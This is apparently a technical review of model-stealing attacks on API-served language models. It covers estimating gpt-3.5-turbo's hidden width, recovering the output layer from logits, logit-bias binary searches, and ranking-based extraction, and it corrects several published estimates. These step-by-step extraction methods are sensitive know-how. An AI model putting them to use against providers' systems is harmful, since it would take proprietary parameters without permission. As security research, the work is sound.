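Finlayson and colleagues published a less certain estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. Between 1 and 19 February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from version 0125 of the model, using their method for APIs that give varying answers to the same call. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. The team took this as an upper limit on the hidden dimension and guessed that the true value was 4,096.

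They reasoned that language models traditionally have widths that are powers of two, such as 4,096 (2¹²), and that errors in the data can only add dimensions. A corrupted output generally lies outside the model's subspace and so adds a dimension. With 504 corrupted outputs, a model with a width of 4,096 would appear to have a width of 4,600.

The second part explains how a reading could be too high, but moving the drop from 4,096 to between 4,600 and 4,650 would take 504 to 554 corrupted outputs, or about one in every eleven or twelve. The team's successful test on Pythia doesn't rule this out, because the team could read those open models' probabilities directly. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they had to assemble each output from many calls, which different copies of the model might have answered. If OpenAI had changed the output matrix during those 19 days, that would also have added dimensions.

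The corruption hypothesis can be tested by removing outputs from the collection one at a time. Removing a corrupted output should lower the rank by one, because no other output shares its extra direction, while removing a sound one should leave the rank unchanged, because thousands of others span the same subspace. Collecting more outputs would also test the hypothesis. If one output in twelve is corrupted, the drop should move by about 80 positions for every 1,000 outputs added, but if the drop marks the true width, it should not move. The team mentions neither check in its account of the estimate.

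The first part of the reasoning is weaker, because hidden dimensions aren't always powers of two. LLaMA models come in widths of 5,120 and 6,656 as well as 4,096 and 8,192. GPT-3's width is 12,288, and Carlini's team measured 1,536 for OpenAI's babbage-002.

Erdil (2024), in *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, proposed 4,608 instead and gave it about even odds. This number is 9 × 512 and lies within the range where the singular values dropped, so it assumes few or no corrupted outputs. Erdil's argument is based on the Nvidia A100, a chip that many providers used to run language models. When the A100 multiplies matrices, it divides the result into tiles and distributes them among its 108 processing units. Because 108 is divisible by nine, the tiles for a width of 4,608 can be spread evenly across the units. For example, if each tile is 128 columns wide, 4,608 columns make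 36 tiles, and three rows of tiles occupy all 108 units. A width of 4,096 makes only 32 tiles per row, so three rows leave twelve units idle.

This shows that 4,608 would have been a sensible choice for a model running on A100 chips, but not that OpenAI chose it. Still, 4,608 fits the measurement more closely than 4,096, which would also require an explanation for hundreds of bad outputs.

Neither number seems to have been publicly confirmed. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta's slides of 8 April 2024, *How to Find ChatGPT’s Hidden Size, and Other Low-rank Logit Tricks*, still gave the width as approximately 4,096. OpenAI's confirmation of Carlini's measurements can't settle the question, because the two teams examined different versions. Carlini's team measured 1106 and the instruct model, while OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* presents 0125 as a new model. OpenAI may have kept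 the same width, but neither paper establishes this.

The evidence therefore supports only an upper limit of roughly 4,650 on the width of version 0125. Even this limit assumes that the model had no directions too weak to measure, like those in GPT-2 Small.

### From width to number of parameters

People usually want to know a model's width because it hints at the total number of parameters. Finlayson and colleagues note that most known models with a width of 4,096 have around seven billion parameters, and infer that gpt-3.5-turbo probably uses a similar number for each token. They acknowledge that width alone doesn't determine the number of parameters.

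Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, give a formula that shows what is missing. For a model built like LLaMA, with L layers, and leaving out a negligible term,

parameters ≈ 2vd + L · (2 + 2g + 3f) · d²

The first term counts the parameters in the output matrix and in an equally large matrix that turns input tokens into vectors. In each layer, the attention component has two d × d matrices and two that are g times that size. The feed-forward component has three matrices, each f times the size of a d × d matrix. For Llama 3 8B, g is 1/4 and f is 3.5, so each layer has 13d² parameters. With a width of 4,096, 32 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000, the total is about eight billion parameters.

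Logits reveal d but not L, g or f. For a width of 4,096, the same formula gives 4.5 billion parameters with 16 layers and 11.5 billion with 48, the smallest and largest depths among the models that Ellis's team tested. Finlayson's team rejects such alternatives on the grounds that unusually wide or narrow models often perform worse. Seven billion is therefore a reasonable default, though a developer can depart from the usual proportions. The uncertainty about the width matters less, since at equal depth a width of 4,608 instead of 4,096 adds about 27 per cent to the parameters in the layers.

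Ellis's team tried to measure the missing depth, L, from response times, a side channel that the two 2024 papers exclude. The time to process a long prompt of length n grows roughly in proportion to L · d · n², so someone who knows the width, d, can solve for L. But even with the correct width, the team's estimates of total parameter count were wrong by about 50 per cent on average for models with at least three billion parameters.

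Width is an even poorer guide to size in a mixture-of-experts model, which has several feed-forward components, called experts, in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them. Suppose the eight-billion-parameter model above had eight experts per layer and used one for each token. It would still use about eight billion parameters per token, but would have about 47 billion in total. Its hidden state would still have 4,096 entries, so the singular values couldn't distinguish the two designs.

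This is why Finlayson's team limits its estimate to active parameters, those the model uses for a given token, and warns that the total may be much higher. Erdil thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably had three or four times as many total parameters as active ones, but didn't derive that factor from any measurement.

### Measuring without logit bias

The measurements of OpenAI's models used logit bias to obtain the logprobs of chosen tokens. Ellis and colleagues asked whether the width can still be measured when the API has no logit bias and returns only the logprob of each sampled token. Their method, NightVision, sends the same prompt repeatedly until the model has produced many different tokens, each with its logprob.

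Q needs the same tokens for every prompt, so the team looks for prompts that leave the model very uncertain about the next token, such as strings of emoji, Braille or mathematical symbols. It also sets the temperature to 2, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent. After sampling each prompt many times, it discards the prompts and tokens with too many gaps, until every remaining token has appeared at least once for every remaining prompt. The number of remaining prompts and the number of remaining tokens must both exceed d.

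This takes so many samples because a token must appear at least once under every prompt. If a model chose among 50,000 tokens with equal probability, the probability of a given token not appearing in N samples would be about exp(−N/50,000). For the token to have a reasonable chance of appearing under each of 20,000 prompts, this probability must be at most about 1 in 20,000, which requires roughly 500,000 samples per prompt. Real models favour some tokens over others, which makes the rare ones harder to collect, although discarding the most difficult prompts helps.

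The team used up to a million samples per prompt on 32 open models with widths between 576 and 4,096. The width estimates were off by 23 per cent on average. They were exact for four models and within 10 per cent for twelve. The team rounds its estimates to multiples of 128, so they cannot be exact for a width such as 576. The largest errors, between 49 and 64 per cent, occurred on models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families. For Llama 3.1 8B, there were too few samples to reveal all the directions, so the team could obtain only a lower limit.

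NightVision typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at one dollar per million tokens. Ellis's team calculates that, to reach an error of 30 per cent or less, NightVision needs 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the Carlini team's single-logprob method with a bias of −1. This understates the difference, because it assumes the older method recovers logits for the whole vocabulary. If that method recovered them for only slightly more than d tokens per prompt, it would need about 24 times fewer tokens still, given a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width d of 4,096. An error of 30 per cent around 4,096 also spans about 2,900 to 5,300, which is too wide to distinguish 4,096 from 4,608.

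## Recovering the output matrix, and what cannot be recovered

Carlini and colleagues use the singular value decomposition of the stack of logit vectors, Q, to find both a model's width and a version of its output matrix, W. A subset of the tokens is enough to measure the width, but recovering the matrix requires the logits of all v tokens, because each token has its own row in W.

### From stacked logits to WG

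The decomposition writes Q as a product of three matrices:

Q = UΣVᵀ

The observer keeps only the d components above the gap in the singular values. U (v × d) then holds the patterns of logits in its columns, the diagonal matrix Σ (d × d) holds the singular values, and Vᵀ (d × n) holds each pattern's weights across the prompts. The columns of V are perpendicular to each other and have length one, so VᵀV is the identity matrix, and multiplying both sides by V gives QV = UΣ. Since Q also equals WH,

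UΣ = WHV = WG, where G = HV

The observer has calculated UΣ, which equals the output matrix multiplied by a d × d matrix G. G is invertible as long as the hidden states in H span all d dimensions. The observer can't calculate G because it depends on those hidden states.

Any d linearly independent logit vectors, placed side by side, would also form W times an unknown d × d matrix. The decomposition has the advantage of using more than d prompts, which improves the precision. For the model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two, the logit vectors (1, 2, 3, 0) and (2, 1, 3, 3) are enough:

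| Token | True row of W | Recovered row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| 4 | (2, −1) | (0, 3) |

Here G has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). Every linear relation between tokens is the same in both columns of the table. For example, the third row is the sum of the first two. Lengths and angles differ between the columns. The true rows of tokens 1 and 2 are at right angles, while the recovered ones are about 37 degrees apart, so the recovered matrix gives no reliable measure of how similar two tokens are in the model.

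For a model with d = 1,024 and v = 50,257, W has about 51.5 million entries and G about 1.05 million, so the unknown share is d/v, or 2 per cent. The share is larger for models that are wide relative to their vocabulary, such as LLaMA 7B (13 per cent) and LLaMA 65B (26 per cent). A further d numbers cannot be recovered from the softmax's output, because adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

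"Stealing the last layer" therefore means learning only the output subspace, which is less than the phrase suggests. Knowing W up to an arbitrary invertible matrix G is equivalent to knowing this subspace, since the columns of WG span it for every such G. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the final layer in the other team's paper corresponds to the model's "image", their term.

### Why no query can reveal W itself

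If the hidden states were public, the observer could solve Q = WH for W directly. Carlini and colleagues cite work from 2021 by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues that extracted a private final layer in this situation, where the rest of the model was a known public encoder. With secret hidden states, the observer faces an ambiguity that more queries can't remove. For any invertible d × d matrix S,

Wh = (WS⁻¹)(Sh)

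A model with output matrix WS⁻¹ and hidden states Sh would return the same logits. To complete the argument, Carlini's team has to show that a real network could produce Sh.

This is easy if the network's last step before W is multiplication by a matrix M, because replacing M with SM gives the required hidden states. A transformer, the usual design for language models, is more complicated because it carries a running vector x from layer to layer. Each layer reads x through one matrix and adds its result to x through another. Suppose we multiply every matrix that writes to x by S on the left, including the one that supplies the initial value, and replace every matrix A that reads from x with AS⁻¹. The running vector is then Sx throughout, and since (AS⁻¹)(Sx) = Ax, every layer computes what it did before.

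Normalisation restricts the choice of S. Modern transformers rescale x to a standard length before each layer, and a general S changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors. The argument still works if S is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection), because such a matrix preserves lengths. LayerNorm also centres x, which requires S to map the all-ones vector to itself or its negative.

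For models with normalisation, the proof thus shows only that an orthogonal matrix must remain unknown, while the decomposition leaves an arbitrary invertible matrix G unknown. When d = 1,024, an orthogonal matrix has about 524,000 free parameters, half as many as G, so the outputs should in principle determine the other half.

### Accuracy and cost

Measuring the error requires the true weights. Carlini and colleagues use least squares to find the d × d matrix that brings the recovered matrix as close as possible to W. This is d separate problems, each with v equations and d unknowns. They then calculate the root-mean-square (RMS) difference between the entries of the aligned matrix and those of W.

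| Model | RMS error |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.00005 |
| OpenAI ada | 0.0005 |
| OpenAI babbage | 0.0007 |
| Randomly initialised weights, for comparison | 0.02 |

The paper describes the random error as more than 100 to 500 times the reconstruction error. That fits the Pythia and LLaMA models, but for GPT-2, ada and babbage the factor is about 30 to 50.

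The alignment step can't account for the small error, even though it adjusts d² numbers to fit the true weights. It would remove only a fraction d/v of the squared error if the recovered matrix were random and unrelated to the true one. With ada's width and a vocabulary of 50,257, this would lower the RMS error by about 1 per cent.

Recovering the matrix took fewer than 20 million calls and cost $4 for ada, and took fewer than 40 million calls and cost $12 for babbage. These limits are consistent with the reference-token method, which needs vd/4 calls, or about 13 million for ada and 26 million for babbage.

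In a note to their results, Carlini and colleagues say they did not recover the matrices of babbage-002 and the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, in order to preserve the security of the weights. They estimated that recovering them would cost $12 for babbage-002, $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and $8,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. But in the paper's main text they say the full attack worked on all five OpenAI models. The note is probably right, since they report in their blog post that they recovered the layers of ada and babbage but only the sizes of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. The figure of under $2,000 in the paper's abstract, which Zhou and colleagues repeat in their survey, applies to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and not to the chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106.

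### From an arbitrary matrix to a rotation

The information that could reduce G to a rotation comes from the final normalisation. RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common types, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so every result has the same length. If this length counts as one unit, the hidden states lie on a sphere of radius one in d dimensions. (A learned scaling of each coordinate usually follows, but since it is linear, the derivation can treat it as part of W.)

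Let W̃ = WG be the recovered matrix. For each prompt, the observer can solve the equation W̃y = Wh for y, a vector of d coordinates. Then h = Gy, and since h has length one,

yᵀ(GᵀG)y = 1

This equation describes an ellipsoid, which is a sphere stretched by different amounts in different directions. The matrix A = GᵀG is the same for all prompts, and the equation is linear in the entries of A. Each output therefore gives one linear equation, and enough of them determine A.

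The next step is to find a matrix M with MᵀM = A, for which a standard method called Cholesky decomposition exists. M is generally not G, but (MG⁻¹)ᵀ(MG⁻¹) is the identity matrix, so MG⁻¹ is some orthogonal matrix O. It follows that M = OG, and

W̃M⁻¹ = WG(OG)⁻¹ = WO⁻¹

The observer now has W up to a rotation or reflection, which is the most that the impossibility proof allows.

In the toy model, the hidden states (1, 2) and (2, 1) have the same length. Suppose normalisation gives every hidden state this length. The first two outputs have the coordinates (1, 0) and (0, 1) because they are the columns of W̃. A third prompt returns the logits (−1, 2, 1, −4), which equal 5/3 of the first output minus 4/3 of the second. Substituting the three pairs of coordinates into the equation gives 1 for the diagonal entries of A and 0.8 for the off-diagonal entry. The observer can then take the recovered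 rows r and s for any two tokens and calculate the dot product of their true rows, up to a common scale, as rA⁻¹sᵀ. For tokens 1 and 2 the result is zero, which shows that their true rows are at right angles.

Some models add a fixed bias vector after normalising, which moves the ellipsoid's centre away from the origin. Carlini and colleagues handle this by subtracting one output from all the others and solving for the centre along with A. Since A is symmetric, it has d(d + 1)/2 different entries. In total, the procedure collects

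d(d + 1)/2 + d + 1

outputs. For d = 1,024 this is 525,825, and for d = 4,096 it is about 8.4 million, whereas the recovery of WG needs only slightly more than d.

Solving n equations in n unknowns takes time proportional to n³. Since n is roughly d²/2, the time grows as d⁶, so doubling the width d multiplies it by 64. Carlini's team considered this prohibitive for large production models and demonstrated the method on Pythia-14M, a very small open model.

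### How far the ellipsoid method scales

Real hidden states lie slightly inside the sphere, because normalisation layers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, found that this sometimes made the original fitting method fail on small models, because that method fits a general quadratic surface, which need not be an ellipsoid when the data contain errors. They replaced it with a method that can only return ellipsoids, and tested this on a model with one million parameters and a width of 64. The recovered stretching factors, rotation and bias closely matched the true values, although the stretching factors were consistently a little too small.

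Collecting more outputs improved the fit until the error from the constant dominated. The team also found that the lengths of hidden states clustered more tightly around one in Llama 3, which has a width of 4,096, than in a model of width 64. This source of error should therefore matter less for production models, for which cost is a much bigger obstacle.

The team assumes an API that lets the user get the logprobs of at least d chosen tokens for every prompt. Even with the shortcut through the output subspace, the number of calls grows slightly faster than d³. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the team estimated a cost of $1,056 for babbage-002 and about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, using 4,650 as the upper limit on its width. For a 70-billion-parameter model at gpt-4-turbo's price, the team estimated $16.5 million.

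The team also timed the fitting step in up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors. Extrapolating to a 70-billion-parameter model gave thousands of years, though the team warns that the estimate is only meant to give an intuition. A well-funded attacker would have more than 64 processors. Solving 8.4 million equations by ordinary elimination requires about 4 × 10²⁰ operations and storage for a matrix of roughly 560 terabytes. A supercomputer doing 10¹⁸ operations per second could in principle finish in under an hour, if rounding errors didn't ruin the fit. Finlayson and colleagues, who propose the ellipsoid as a signature that is hard to forge, acknowledge that this difficulty falls far short of a cryptographic guarantee.

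### Two other ideas for removing the ambiguity

In their 2024 paper, Finlayson and colleagues suggested a shortcut that uses the rows of W instead of the hidden states. They observed that the rows in Pythia models all have small lengths, and proposed looking for the version of W in which every row has length one. They didn't test this, and it can't work for large models because there are too few equations. Each token supplies one equation, for a total of v, while the unknown symmetric matrix again has d(d + 1)/2 entries. With v = 50,257, the equations can determine the matrix only if d is at most 316. For ada's width of 1,024, there would be more than ten unknowns per equation, even if all the rows had equal lengths.

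Carlini and colleagues suggest exploiting quantisation, which stores each weight in 4 or 8 bits to save memory. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. Almost none of the infinitely many matrices WG would consist entirely of allowed values, so an attacker could search for one that does. This might recover W nearly bit for bit, except for the order of its columns, because reordering them doesn't change any entry's value.

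The search is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and some encryption systems are based on similar problems. Carlini's team notes that particular cases might still be easy. Finlayson and colleagues raise a more practical objection, which is that developers generally don't quantise the last layer, and without quantisation there is no grid to search for.

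### What the layer is worth

For LLaMA 7B, the output matrix contains about 131 million numbers, just under 2 per cent of the model's parameters. An attacker who had only this matrix couldn't run the model, because they would lack the layers that turn a prompt into a hidden state. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the matrix. They considered the result important mainly because no one had previously extracted precise information about a deployed transformer.

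The recovered layer reveals the model's width, makes later full outputs cheaper to obtain, and gives the attacker the hidden state for every prompt, in the coordinates y = G⁻¹h. Carlini's team suggests that it might also improve other attacks, or that a customer might learn how a provider's fine-tuning service works by comparing the last layer before and after training.

It can also expose tokens that the model can never rank first, whatever the prompt, as Finlayson and colleagues explain. This happens when a token's row is a weighted average of other rows. In the toy model, row 1 is the average of rows 2 and 4, so the first token's logit is always the average of theirs and never the highest. The observer can see this without knowing G, because the recovered rows have the same relation: (1, 2) is the average of (2, 1) and (0, 3). An attacker could put such tokens in a prompt to provoke unexpected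 behaviour, although earlier work that Finlayson and colleagues cite found that they rarely occur in practice.

Finlayson's team concluded that the harm to providers is small, because a competitor can neither fully reconstruct the matrix nor use it to improve its own model. Carlini's team left open whether such attacks add to the threat from distillation, in which a competitor trains a substitute on the model's answers. Neither paper demonstrates an attack that uses the recovered matrix to cause further damage, so its present value appears low.

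### Why the next layer is out of reach

An attacker who has the last layer can convert outputs into hidden states, but cannot use the same method to recover the layer before it. The method depends on finding a low-dimensional subspace inside a larger space, and the hidden states contain no such subspace because they already span all d dimensions.

If the preceding step were a plain matrix multiplication, it would merge with W into a single matrix, and no query could separate the two. Nonlinear functions prevent this merging, but they also destroy the rank pattern. Suppose the inputs to two ReLU units are always multiples of (1, −1), so they span one dimension. The ReLUs turn (1, −1) into (1, 0) and (−1, 1) into (0, 1), which span two dimensions. An observer could not tell from the rank of the outputs that the inputs spanned only one. In a transformer, the final running vector is also a sum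 of contributions from all the layers, which the attacker would first have to separate.

Recent work has recovered deeper components only by assuming more access than an API gives. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) study a model with a single attention head, a unit that combines information from different positions in a text. The model takes a sequence of vectors, averages them using softmax weights computed from a secret d × d matrix, and returns the dot product of this average with a secret vector.

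The attack starts with sequences of length one, where the softmax weight is always one, so d queries reveal the secret vector. With two vectors in the sequence, the softmax depends only on the difference between their scores. The attacker can work out the weight from the output, invert the softmax and obtain a linear equation in the entries of the secret matrix. About d² queries are enough to determine every entry, which is roughly a million queries for d = 1,024.

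This attack needs arbitrary vectors as inputs, whereas an API accepts only tokens. It also needs to read the attention unit's output directly, with no later layers in between. The result doesn't extend to attention with several heads, which language models usually use. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that with several heads, different parameters can produce exactly the same function, so the parameters can't be recovered without further assumptions. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) addresses this case.

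Shi and Fu's method for extracting feed-forward blocks needs similarly direct access. It also requires knowing the block's dimensions and activation function in advance, and they didn't test what happens if this information is wrong.

A nonlinear step hides the layers before it only from someone who sees just the final output, and some privacy schemes also give the customer the values between layers. These schemes avoid slow encrypted computation by running the nonlinear steps on the customer's computer, which therefore receives their inputs. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) reports extracting weights under such a scheme and obtaining a copy good enough to use for planning attacks on the original.

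A learner can also try to recover the model's output distribution instead of its layers. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that a polynomial number of logit queries is enough if the model's logits have approximately low rank. Without queries, the same task is believed to be intractable even for some models of rank two. The guarantee covers the probabilities that the learned copy assigns to text, and the copy's internal parameters need not resemble the original's.

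## Services that return only tokens or token rankings

The procedures described so far need at least one logprob per answer. A provider can withhold all logprobs and return only the token that the model picks. If the API accepts a logit bias, the user can still find the gap between each token's logit and the highest one. It equals the smallest bias that makes the model pick that token.

### Searching for one token's gap

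The user sets the temperature to zero, so that the service always picks the token with the highest logit after biasing. Let g be the gap between the top token and token i. With a bias of b on token i, the API returns token i if b is larger than g, and the top token if b is smaller. The user can therefore run a binary search, testing the middle of the remaining range each time. For the gap of 10.8 from the earlier example and a range of 0 to 100, the search goes as follows:

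| Query | Bias on token i | Token returned | Remaining range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | i | 0 to 50 |
| 2 | 25 | i | 0 to 25 |
| 3 | 12.5 | i | 0 to 12.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | top | 6.25 to 12.5 |
| 5 | 9.38 | top | 9.38 to 12.5 |
| 6 | 10.94 | i | 9.38 to 10.94 |
| 7 | 10.16 | top | 10.16 to 10.94 |
| 8 | 10.55 | top | 10.55 to 10.94 |
| 9 | 10.74 | top | 10.74 to 10.94 |
| 10 | 10.84 | i | 10.74 to 10.84 |

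Ten queries narrow an interval of width 100 to 100/2¹⁰, or about 0.1, and each further query halves it. In general, narrowing an interval from width B to width ε takes log₂(B/ε) queries per token. Repeating the search for every token gives the full logit vector, up to an additive constant.

Morris and colleagues published the first version of this search in November 2023. Their version starts with a tiny bias, doubles it until the API returns token i, and then bisects between zero and that value, so it doesn't need a known range. They tested it on a local copy of Llama 2 that imitated such an API and found that it extracted useful logits in fewer queries than plain repeated sampling.

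The difference in query count between sampling and binary search comes from unlikely tokens. A token whose logit is 10.8 below the top token's has a probability of at most one in 49,000. Estimating that probability to within about 10 per cent by sampling requires the token to appear around a hundred times, which takes about five million samples. Those samples cover the whole vocabulary at once, whereas the binary search needs ten queries for each token, or a million for a vocabulary of 100,000. Even five million samples give almost no information about tokens a thousand times rarer, while the search still needs only ten queries for each.

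Since March 2024, OpenAI's logit bias has affected which token is chosen but not the returned logprobs. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find a target token's logprob by using both. The user reads the top token's logprob, finds the smallest bias that makes the API choose the target token, and subtracts that bias from the logprob. If the top logprob is −0.5 and the bias is 10.8, the target's logprob is −11.3. (The paper adds the bias, which would make the target more likely than the top token.) This helps a user who wants the logprobs of only a few tokens, because without the top logprob, the user would have to measure the bias for the whole vocabulary to calculate any probabilities.

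The search still can't reach a token whose gap exceeds the largest permitted bias, although Carlini and colleagues note that negative biases on the most likely tokens can extend the range to up to twice that limit. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) point out in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* that reading several positions in one call is also hard, because one set of biases has to suit them all.

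If the provider doesn't allow a temperature of zero, a single answer no longer shows which of two tokens has the higher logit after the bias is applied. The user can still repeat the query and count how often each token appears. At a temperature of one, the ratio of token i's count to the top token's count tends towards exp(b − g), where b is the bias added to token i and g is how far its unbiased logit falls below the top token's. When the two tokens are about equally likely and others rarely appear, some 400 answers determine g to within about 0.1. The attack therefore still works, but it needs many more queries.

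### A correction to the published cost

Finlayson and colleagues (2024) estimate that the one-token search takes 800,000 calls per full output, for v = 100,000, B = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶. That is eight calls per token, which matches the base-10 logarithm of B/ε = 10⁸. But each answer distinguishes only two cases, so the logarithm must be to base 2, which gives 26.6. The search therefore takes 27 calls per token, or about 2.7 million per output. The cost of collecting the 4,096 outputs that span the output subspace rises in proportion, from the published $16,384 to about $55,000.

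According to the same paper, the shortcut through the output subspace also works here. Searching for only about d tokens per prompt takes about 110,000 calls when d = 4,096. A customer who had collected the subspace before a provider withdrew its logprobs could therefore still obtain full outputs with this smaller number of calls.

### Biasing hundreds of tokens at once

When a request biases one token, the API can return only two answers. Carlini and colleagues developed two methods that use all 300 biases OpenAI accepted per request.

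Suppose the user biases N tokens and the API returns token k. Then token k's biased logit is at least as high as that of every other token j:

ℓₖ + bₖ ≥ ℓⱼ + bⱼ

One answer therefore gives an inequality for every other token. The user keeps a lower and an upper limit on each token's gap, sets each token's bias midway between its limits, and updates all the limits after each answer.

For example, suppose two tokens have gaps to the top token of g₁ = 10.8 and g₂ = 30, which the user doesn't know.

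| Query | Biases on tokens 1 and 2 | Token returned | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 50 | 1 | g₁ ≤ 50 and g₁ ≤ g₂ |
| 2 | 25, 50 | 2 | g₂ ≤ 50 and g₂ ≤ g₁ + 25 |
| 3 | 25, 25 | 1 | g₁ ≤ 25 |
| 4 | 12.5, 25 | 1 | g₁ ≤ 12.5 and g₂ ≥ g₁ + 12.5 |

The fourth answer also lowers the upper limit for token 2, although the API didn't return that token. Since g₁ is at most 12.5 and g₂ is at most g₁ + 25, g₂ can't exceed 37.5. After four queries, g₁ lies between 0 and 12.5, and g₂ between 12.5 and 37.5. Two separate binary searches with two queries each would have left both intervals 25 wide. The advantage is small with two tokens and grows with N.

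With 300 tokens, the user needs a systematic way to chain the inequalities. Carlini's team treats each token as a point and each inequality as a one-way link between two points, with the permitted difference as its length. The tightest upper limit on a token's gap is then the length of the shortest path to it from the top token. In the example, that path runs through token 1 and has a length of 12.5 + 25 = 37.5. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds all the limits in time proportional to N³. For N = 300, this takes no longer than waiting for the API's next answer.

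This calculation assumes that the API always returns the same token for the same query. If it didn't, one false inequality could permanently exclude the true value. The user might notice the error, because contradictory inequalities produce a round trip of negative length on the map, which never happens when all the inequalities are true.

### Balancing the biases

Setting every bias to the middle of its interval works poorly when N is large. The API returns the top token only if all 300 gaps are larger than their biases. If each gap is equally likely to lie anywhere within its interval, the probability of this is 1 in 2³⁰⁰. The API also returns tokens with wide intervals far more often than tokens with narrow ones, so the user rarely obtains the inequalities needed to estimate the gaps for the narrow ones more precisely.

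An answer is most informative when all possible answers are about equally likely. The team's improved method therefore lowers the biases until the top token wins with a probability of exactly 1/(N + 1). If a token's gap lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, its bias becomes

b = L + (1 − c)(U − L), where c = (N + 1)^(−1/N)

Each gap exceeds its bias with probability c, and all N do so with probability cᴺ = 1/(N + 1), as required. For N = 1, c is 1/2 and the method reduces to binary search. For N = 300, c is about 0.981, so each bias lies just under 2 per cent of the way up its interval. In the first query, with a range of 0 to 100, every token gets a bias of about 1.9 instead of 50.

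Carlini and colleagues compared the methods by the average number of bits on which the recovered logits agreed with the true ones:

| Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Many tokens, middle of each interval | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Many tokens, balanced biases | 18.0 | 3.7 |
| Reference token, with top-5 logprobs | 23.0 | 0.25 |

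Balancing the biases improved precision and reduced the number of queries needed. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the balanced method would recover a full output in 370,000 queries, compared with 25,000 for the reference-token method, which uses logprobs. Without logprobs, the attack therefore needs about 15 times as many queries and is somewhat less precise.

Precision matters when measuring the hidden dimension because errors in the logits create false singular values. With 2,100 prompts and 2,100 tokens, independent errors from intervals 0.1 wide would produce singular values of up to about 2.6, which would hide any real component smaller than that. Ten queries of one-token search may therefore be too few. The balanced method would need about 16 million queries to recover the same 4.4 million logits, compared with 1.1 million when logprobs are available.

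### The smallest possible number of queries

Carlini and colleagues also calculated how far any such method could improve. Their argument compares the information the user wants with the information in each answer. Suppose the logits are independent and each is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width B. Locating one of them to within ε means choosing among B/ε possibilities, which takes log₂(B/ε) bits. If the user can bias N tokens at a time, each answer is one of about N tokens and carries at most log₂ N bits. The number of queries per logit is therefore at least

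log₂(B/ε) / log₂ N

With B = 100 and N = 300, log₂ B is 6.64 and log₂ N is 8.23. For m bits of precision, meaning ε = 2⁻ᵐ, the minimum is (6.64 + m)/8.23 queries per logit. The paper gives 1.53 for 6 bits and 3.57 for 23 bits because it rounds the coefficients before multiplying; the unrounded values are 1.54 and 3.60. At 18 bits, the minimum is about 3.0, so the balanced method's 3.7 queries look close to optimal, though the team describes the method only as within a factor of two.

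The measured bits and the bits in the formula don't seem to be the same quantity, so the comparison is loose. A one-token search gains at most one bit per query, so starting from a range of 100, it would need about 14 queries (6.64 + 7.2) to reach 7.2 bits as the formula counts them. The team's test used only 10. Either the measured bits count something else, such as the significant digits of each logit, or the test began with a narrower range.

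Real logits also aren't uniform or independent. Carlini's team expects most of them to cluster around a typical value, so a search that started there could need fewer queries than the formula allows. The shortcut through the output subspace reduces the number of queries further. At 3.7 queries for each of about d logits, a model with d = 4,096 would take about 15,000 queries per full output, fewer than the 25,000 that the reference-token method needs with logprobs but without the subspace.

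### What the order of tokens reveals

Some interfaces could return tokens ranked by probability without returning the probabilities. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that full rankings are enough to recover the output matrix approximately, up to the usual d × d ambiguity. In 2024, returning only rankings would have seemed safe if the API also had no logit bias, because Carlini and colleagues wrote that all their attacks needed a logit bias, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without one.

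They present this as overturning the assumption that stealing the last layer requires logprobs. The two binary-search methods and their variants had already undermined that assumption for APIs with logit bias. The new result is that an outsider needs neither logprobs nor biases, so no numbers pass between the user and the model in either direction. (NightVision, the method of Ellis and colleagues, needs no biases either, but it does need logprobs.)

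A user who can ban enough tokens can obtain a full ranking of the vocabulary even if the service returns only tokens. They request the most likely token at a temperature of zero, ban it, and repeat, which takes about v calls for a vocabulary of v tokens. Carlini's team had suggested replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens to prevent its own attack. Such a list hides the size of the gaps between logits, but a user can still recover the ranking this way.

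Rankings constrain the output matrix because a model with d smaller than v can't produce every order. In the toy model from the first section, token 1's logit is always the average of the logits of tokens 2 and 4, so token 1 always ranks between them unless they tie. Only eight of the 24 orders satisfy this rule, and the model can produce all eight. An observer could infer the rule from enough rankings. But almost any other third row in W would allow the same eight orders, so they reveal very little about that row.

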